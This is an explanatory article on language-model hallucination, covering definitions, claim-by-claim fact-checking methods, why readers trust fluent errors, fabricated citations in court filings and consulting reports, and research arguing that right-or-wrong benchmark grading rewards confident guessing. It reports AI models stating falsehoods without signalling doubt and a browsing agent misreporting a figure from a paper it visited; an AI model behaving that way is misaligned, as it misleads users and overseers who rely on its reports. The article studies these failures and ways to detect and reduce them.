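# Hallucination as a silent failure, and how to detect it by verifying individual claims

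## What a hallucination is and what it means to verify a claim

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, without signalling doubt. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a model gets a date wrong or invents a court case, the error reads as fluently as the text around it. Hallucination is therefore a silent failure, with no error message or other sign that something went wrong. Errors used to be easier to spot because older, weaker language models often produced plain nonsense, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

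Researchers took the word "hallucination" from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Some of them prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", since a program perceives nothing. A bigger problem is that people who use the word mean different things by it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors, as would Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a company announcing that a new technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". A buyer cannot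 tell what fell by 40% without knowing which errors the company counted.

### Contradiction, addition and conflict with the world

Liu and colleagues trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Research on automatic summaries then defined it more exactly. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied programs that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, and sorted the hallucinations by where the material came from.

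An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source. One article in the study was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A program's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but gives no indication that he had held it. Later authors often use the term only for outright contradictions of the source. In an example invented by Liu and colleagues, the company TechCorp misses analysts' expectations in the source article but exceeds them in the summary.

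An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the source. For example, another program working from the same London article wrote about a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article.

As language models took on general questions, which people often ask without supplying a document, it became common to call an answer a hallucination if it conflicts with facts about the world. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The capital is Riyadh, so the answer is wrong even if no source document was supplied.

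These definitions can give opposite results for the same sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

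*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even after the 2024 Paris games, because the answer agrees with its training data. The definition may suit developers, who know what went into that data. It is less useful to someone checking a finished response, who usually cannot search the data and wants to know whether the statement is right.

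### Factuality and faithfulness

Distinguishing factuality from faithfulness clears up much of the confusion about hallucination. A claim is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if a source document given to the model supports it, whether or not the claim is true.

The London article shows that a claim can be factual without being faithful to its source. The article never gives the year of the election, but one program wrote of "the 2016 London mayoral election", and 2016 was the right year. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a stronger example, in which the user supplies a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998. That answer is correct but contradicts the source. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful but wrong.

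Whether a true addition to a summary is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions as long as they were true, but a lawyer who wants a summary of a contract probably would not. They had three trained annotators examine summaries of 500 articles, written by four programs and by the BBC's own journalists. Between 73% and 79% of each program's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, largely because journalists add background they know. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. When they checked the programs' extrinsic hallucinations, over 90% were false. Those programs were far weaker than current models, so their rates are out of date, but the journalists' result still shows that good writing can be unfaithful by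 a strict standard.

Someone therefore has to choose what to check claims against before checking starts. Liu and colleagues build that choice into their definition of hallucination. They want every evaluation to specify the reference (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Given those choices, each claim c in a response to an input x has a truth status T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. They define a response y as containing a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y), the set of claims in y. This definition is narrower than the one from summarisation, which also counts claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

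### From whole responses to single claims

Under that definition, one false claim makes a response a hallucination, however long the response is. This is logical but not much help to a reader. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model answers a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the first claim is false, but the description of Murakami's novels is fair. Labeling the whole response a hallucination doesn't show the reader which claim to keep. It is more useful to ask which claims the evidence supports. A claim here is one statement that a person or a program can judge by itself, as true or false or as supported or unsupported.

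Journalists had been asking that question about politicians for years, and computer scientists had been trying to automate the work. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) credit Vlachos and Riedel with proposing in 2014 that a program could identify the claims to check, then find appropriate evidence, then produce verdicts. They also recommend that programs label claims as supported or refuted by the evidence rather than as true or false, because a program that compares a claim with Wikipedia has usually not checked whether Wikipedia is right.

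*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) turned the scheme into a public test with 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered claims, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate step, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from looked for evidence in Wikipedia and gave the claim one of three verdicts: Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For Supported and Refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. Some claims needed evidence from more than one page. For example, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, an annotator needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

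NotEnoughInfo can be the right label even when the evidence seems to contradict a claim. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to choose it for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and the description doesn't rule that out. Even with such guidance, annotators sometimes disagreed. On a sample of claims that five annotators labelled, agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

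The program that Thorne and colleagues built for the test retrieved pages, picked sentences from them and classified the claim. It reached the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, where guessing would give about 33%. When they also required the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.87%, so the program had picked the wrong sentences for many of its correct verdicts. Picking the sentences was the hardest step. Current systems use far stronger models for each step but keep the same basic design.

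### Entailment and the four steps

The judging step relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Goldsmith won 70% of the votes" entails "Goldsmith won a majority of the votes", but not the reverse, since 55% would also be a majority. Researchers who work with ordinary language usually use a looser standard, where the first text entails the second if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true.

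Research on summaries gave an early sign that entailment was worth measuring. Maynez and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that an article entailed its summary, and compared the estimates with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The correlation was moderate, at 0.43. For ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, the correlation was below 0.2. The entailment estimates correlated less well with factuality, at 0.26, as one would expect, since a summary can contain true facts that are not in the article.

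*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a typical present-day check, which has four steps. First, a program splits the response into separate claims. It then looks for evidence in a document that the user supplies, in an encyclopedia or through a search engine. Next, a model or pipeline called the checker compares each claim with the evidence and gives it a label, or verdict, of supported, contradicted or not enough evidence. (The names vary, and *Beyond Precision* calls the last one "Not Supported".) The last step is to compute a score from the verdicts, usually factual precision, which is the share of the checked claims that the evidence supports. FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, is also based on factual precision.

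Liu and colleagues take three claims from the TechCorp summary: that revenue was $2.1 billion, that the company exceeded expectations, and that its chief executive praised its strong performance. The source article gives the same revenue figure, but it reports that the company missed expectations and that the chief executive was explaining a shortfall. One claim is supported and two are contradicted, so factual precision is 1/3. The contradicted claims matter more than the fraction because an editor can see from them which words to change.

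### What claim-by-claim checking leaves out

Some sentences should be left out of the check because they can't be verified. Guo and colleagues give "cubist art is beautiful" as an example of an opinion, which no evidence could settle. "I woke up at 7 am today" is a statement of fact, but nobody else can gather evidence for it. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the splitting step should therefore capture everything verifiable in a text and leave out the rest. In a pilot study reported in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), however, human annotators struggled to agree on which claims in scientific text were worth checking.

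Omissions are a more serious gap, because the check covers only the claims a response contains. A summary of a drug leaflet could list the benefits accurately, leave out a dangerous interaction and still score 100%. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, argue that in sensitive fields omissions can do as much harm as false statements. They also describe responses that present one side of a dispute without mentioning that the sources conflict. According to *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when much of the factual content survives. A single true sentence can also mislead if readers infer more from it than it means. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this as a limit of those methods.

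Checking individual claims can also miss faulty reasoning. Suppose a response says that a company changed its logo in February, that sales rose in March, and that the new logo therefore raised sales. The first two claims may be true even though the inference is faulty, and the checker will examine the inference only if the splitting step makes it a separate claim. An arithmetic error is easier to catch because it produces a false statement. Alansari and Luqman cite a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5, which is 30. A bad decision may produce no false statement, which is why Liu and colleagues distinguish planning errors from hallucinations. For example, a program that navigates websites can interpret a page correctly and still take the wrong action.

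Some claims are factual in form but cannot be settled with the available evidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, a population of two million. The retrieved document has nothing on the subject, so the claim's status is unknown. Such verdicts are common. When Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts, claims without support in the retrieved evidence outnumbered both the supported and the contradicted ones in every case, though the models were mostly small and are no longer current. A claim can lack support because the search missed the right page or because the model made it up, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which happened.

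## Why readers miss fluent false statements

Failures in ordinary programs are usually obvious because programmers decided in advance what would count as a failure and wrote code to detect it. A spreadsheet that divides by zero shows an error code in the cell, and an app that can't reach its server displays a message. A language model has no equivalent check for falsehood. It predicts false sentences the same way it predicts true ones, so when it wrongly names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, the program has run normally, and any warning would have to come from the text itself.

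### The cues readers use

Few people can check everything they read, so they are more inclined to believe a text that is well written, detailed and confident, explains itself at length and cites sources. When the author is human, these qualities are some evidence that the text is accurate. Someone who gives the exact date of a court ruling has probably looked it up, since inventing one is risky. An author who doesn't know the date will often leave it out or hedge.

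Language models can produce all of these cues without the knowledge that usually lies behind them. A model trained on many court citations learns that each contains two party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year, and it can fill each slot plausibly whether or not the case exists. It can also write a longer answer on request without having any more information about the subject. Its tone is assured partly because training tends to reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

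Some evidence suggests that readers miss fluent errors without sensing that anything is wrong. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people with scalp electrodes as they viewed text from a model. Their brain responses to hallucinated and accurate words differed only when they correctly recognized the hallucination. The researchers think fluent, plausible text dampens the brain's reaction to a conflict. A simpler explanation is that many readers didn't know the right answer, so they experienced no conflict. The researchers also suggest that recognition may depend on relevant knowledge.

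### Experiments on trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, which are very hard for people without training in those subjects. Others got trivia questions and were told not to look up the answers.

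The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

They first compared calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people give a set of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, they are off by 30 points. Participants' estimates were much further from the models' true accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much. That may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants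 may have expected them to do better.

The second comparison was of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to explain by the choice of questions. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are the scores when participants read the models' ordinary explanations:

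| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. Participants could also choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

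Another experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

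The same experiment tested tone by opening explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants trusted the hesitant answers less. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. Readers do respond to expressions of doubt, but the models' ordinary explanations didn't express it when the models' confidence was low. The accuracy figures are out of date because all three models are old and today's make fewer mistakes. But the effect of length comes from how readers judge answers, so a more accurate model would not necessarily remove it.

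Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations reported less trust. Participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

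### An error that is hard to see

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallucination that almost any reader would accept. An agent, here a language model that operates a web browser, had to investigate an image-captioning model on the site Hugging Face and identify notable performance comparisons. It found the model's research paper and opened the page with the abstract. The abstract reported a 2.8% improvement on CIDEr, a score for how closely a program's captions match captions written by people, but the agent reported a 6.2% improvement.

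Only the number is wrong. The paper exists, it covers the captioning model in question, CIDEr is the correct metric, and the score did go up. A gain of 6.2% is believable, so even someone who works on captioning might not question it. The agent's record of its steps makes the error more convincing because it shows that the agent visited the page. The only way to find the mistake is to compare the number with the abstract, which takes a few seconds if the reader thinks to do it.

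Rosset and colleagues caught the error with an automated checker they had built. It scores an agent's work once from the agent's text alone and again with screenshots of the pages the agent visited, and relies on the screenshots where the two disagree. The researchers say people would probably miss this error.

Outside annotators missed failures when they reviewed 106 recordings of agents at work. At least two people reviewed each recording, after practicing on ten with known answers. They first judged on their own whether the agent had succeeded, then saw a checker's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. Some annotators may simply have deferred to the checker, and many of the failures were not hallucinations.

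One annotator, whose job was to look for failures, described accepting hallucinations despite having the evidence at hand. An agent had listed the services available at some UPS locations, and the annotator accepted the list because the services sounded normal for UPS. When the annotator rechecked the screenshots, none of the services appeared there, and the annotator admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

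### Errors that passed professional review

Court filings provide the longest record of such errors. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers uncovered the fabrication when they looked for the cases and couldn't find them.

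Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it misses any fake citation that nobody noticed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

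The problem also occurs in large commercial disputes. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, describes a $21 million case between two Nigerian oil companies. A barrister in the case based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Courts have an advantage over most readers because each side has a reason to look up what the other side cites. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants alerted the court to made-up quotations and false statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

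A consulting report has no opposing side to check it, and its errors can stay published for months. In October 2025 KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. It withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that it described their use of AI incorrectly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

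GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, had found the problems with an automated search, and one of its experts had reviewed them. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* finds that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately point to a real source. Another 28 get details of a real source wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. About half of the claims attached to the citations also appear to be false or misattributed. For example, the report claimed that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the source it seems to cite is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it inferred from the pattern of mistakes that an AI tool had written the citations. The organizations' complaints to the Financial Times are stronger evidence that the claims themselves were wrong.

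Other large firms have had similar trouble. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) lists four reports with fake footnotes and fabricated citations, which GPTZero also flagged. EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found hallucinations in up to 60% of its references, according to the accountancy publication AB magazine. The published report also contradicted itself, which a reader could have caught without any outside source. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of them were unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

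Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four online archives. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025. Checks by the archives and journals caught only a fraction of them. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found invented references in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. Peer reviewers mostly judge a paper's argument and methods, and may never look up an ordinary-looking reference.

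Most of these incidents involve citations, probably because citations are easy to check. A program can look up millions of cited cases and papers to see whether each one exists. Nobody has run a comparable search for errors like the 6.2% in the captioning example, so the documented cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

### Whether warnings and experience are enough

Publicity about hallucinations hasn't stopped lawyers from missing them. When the first fake citations made the news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". In his blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that prediction naive. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. More lawyers were using AI over that period, so these totals don't show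 that the average lawyer became more careless.

More recently, the number of cases Charlotin logged worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and attributed most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are seeing fewer fake citations, so the decline is not good evidence that they have become better at spotting them.

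Even being caught doesn't always make people check properly, as two extreme examples show. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases in a brief and then filed a corrected version that contained more fake cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

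Experience may also teach readers to look for the wrong signs. In the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. Of those who had, 58% said poor content quality was the main sign. But people can only report the hallucinations they noticed, and those are likely to be the clumsy ones. Someone who learns to distrust bad answers this way will still trust a well-written answer that contains a wrong number. One participant recognized this risk, saying, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

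A general warning that the model can make mistakes applies equally to every sentence in a response, so it gives the reader no more reason to doubt the figure 6.2% than the name of the metric. Expertise should help more, because an expert can sometimes recognize a false statement from memory. But no lawyer remembers every case, and people often ask a model about things they don't know.

Evidence about the particular statement is more useful. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who had web search results alongside a model's output detected hallucinations better than those who had only the output. They also rated the model lower, partly because they could see its mistakes. The researchers point out that this creates a dilemma for developers, because the feature that helps users find errors also makes the product look worse.

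## Why models state falsehoods without signalling doubt

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each reply contained only a date, so someone who asked once would have had no sign that it was a guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives separate reasons for models' errors and for their failure to signal doubt. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The failure to signal doubt comes from post-training, when developers turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant, often by rewarding responses that score well. The usual scoring methods favor a guess over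 an admission of ignorance. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Why generating text is harder than judging it

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text will generally still produce some false text. Their proof compares generating text with judging whether a given text is valid. To generate only valid text, a model must in effect reject every invalid alternative, so a model that judges poorly will also make errors when it generates.

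The proof uses the model itself as the judge. It starts from a finite set of plausible texts, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. Half of the examples in the test come from the training text, which is all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a text if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples it judges wrongly, and the error rate is the probability that a text it generates is an error. For any model,

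error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training data. If a model misclassifies 10% of a birthday test and δ is zero, it must produce wrong birthdays at least 19.5% of the time.

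The inequality holds because both kinds of misjudgment imply that the model generates errors. If the model accepts an error, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid texts, all the texts it rejects, valid or not, must together have the same probability in the model as in the training data, apart from the gap δ. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to this probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must come from errors.

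The factor of 2 therefore comes from the half-and-half test. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* attributes it to mistakes that accumulate from word to word, but the proof doesn't depend on word-by-word prediction.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model to do so. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. In the experiments on trust, calibration meant that confidence matches accuracy. Here it means that the model matches its training text in one respect, which it can do without being accurate.

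The inequality also suggests which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Counting letters is harder because models process text in chunks of several letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a better model of the same data would not help.

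### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the researchers can estimate the floor from the training data. The method goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which uses the Good-Turing estimate from statistics. This estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100, or 20%.

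The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For those people, the model can do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* formalizes this argument. Since training cannot depend on an answer that was not in the data, the answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. The expected misclassification rate on unseen facts is then one half, and multiplying by the factor of 2 in the inequality gives the whole unseen share.

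The resulting theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, the floor on the error rate is about 19%. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points. The floor can't be raised much, because the researchers construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s.

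Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, as that constructed model shows. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked the answer themselves, which has little to do with whether the model has seen it. So pretraining gives a model some of its misplaced confidence before anyone grades its answers.

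The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, and the earlier example of Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia needs another explanation, as do most invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that publications usually appear in several places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet fake citations are the best-documented hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but then the once-seen argument doesn't explain most of the hallucinations that people have caught in court filings and reports.

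### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

A pretrained model that produces false birthdays could still learn in post-training to say that it doesn't know them. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention therefore always scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1. A guess never scores lower than an abstention, and its expected score is higher whenever it has any chance of being right.

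The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a scale of 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to an unhelpful response and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer.

Such grading can reward the less reliable of two models, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. The researchers gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without comment, then added an instruction to guess if unsure because only correct answers earn credit.

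| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no comment | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no comment | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

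Developers use scores from right-or-wrong grading to choose training data, methods and models, so the grading can shape how a model behaves even if nobody intends it to. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link but don't test it by training the same model under different scoring rules. The grading is a better explanation for why a model answers at all than for why it sounds confident, since a grader might well accept "probably September 30" if the date is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds a more direct cause of the confident tone in training on human ratings of responses, which rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

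Evidence from GPT-4, a 2023 model, fits the idea that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Afterward, the two matched less closely. However, the models in the experiments on trust still had usable signals of uncertainty.

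### A rule that makes abstention worthwhile

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty so that it corresponds to a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

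p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better only if p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a mistake.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty, leaving ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

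Penalties for errors are an old idea in AI research too, but test designers have usually applied them after the model has answered. The Nature version proposes an "open rubric", in which each question includes the rules for grading errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that often abstains ranks above one that often guesses depends on the penalty the test designer picked.

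Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewarded guessing. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that benchmark reports routinely include measures of calibration. These would expose overconfidence, but they don't count hallucinations. A model that gets every answer wrong has a perfect calibration score if it reports 0% confidence each time.

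### Testing the open rubric

The Nature version tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this consistency check, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". The researchers tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models from 2025. The table gives average scores without and then with the check.

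| Model | Plain question, no penalty | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer who cared only about that score would leave it out. Under the open rubric, the check raised every score.

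The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining is pointless, and the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. The gain therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from admitting ignorance.

The check also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.28, when the scoring deducted 1 point per error but the question didn't state this penalty. Stating the penalty gave the model a chance to adjust, and raised its score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

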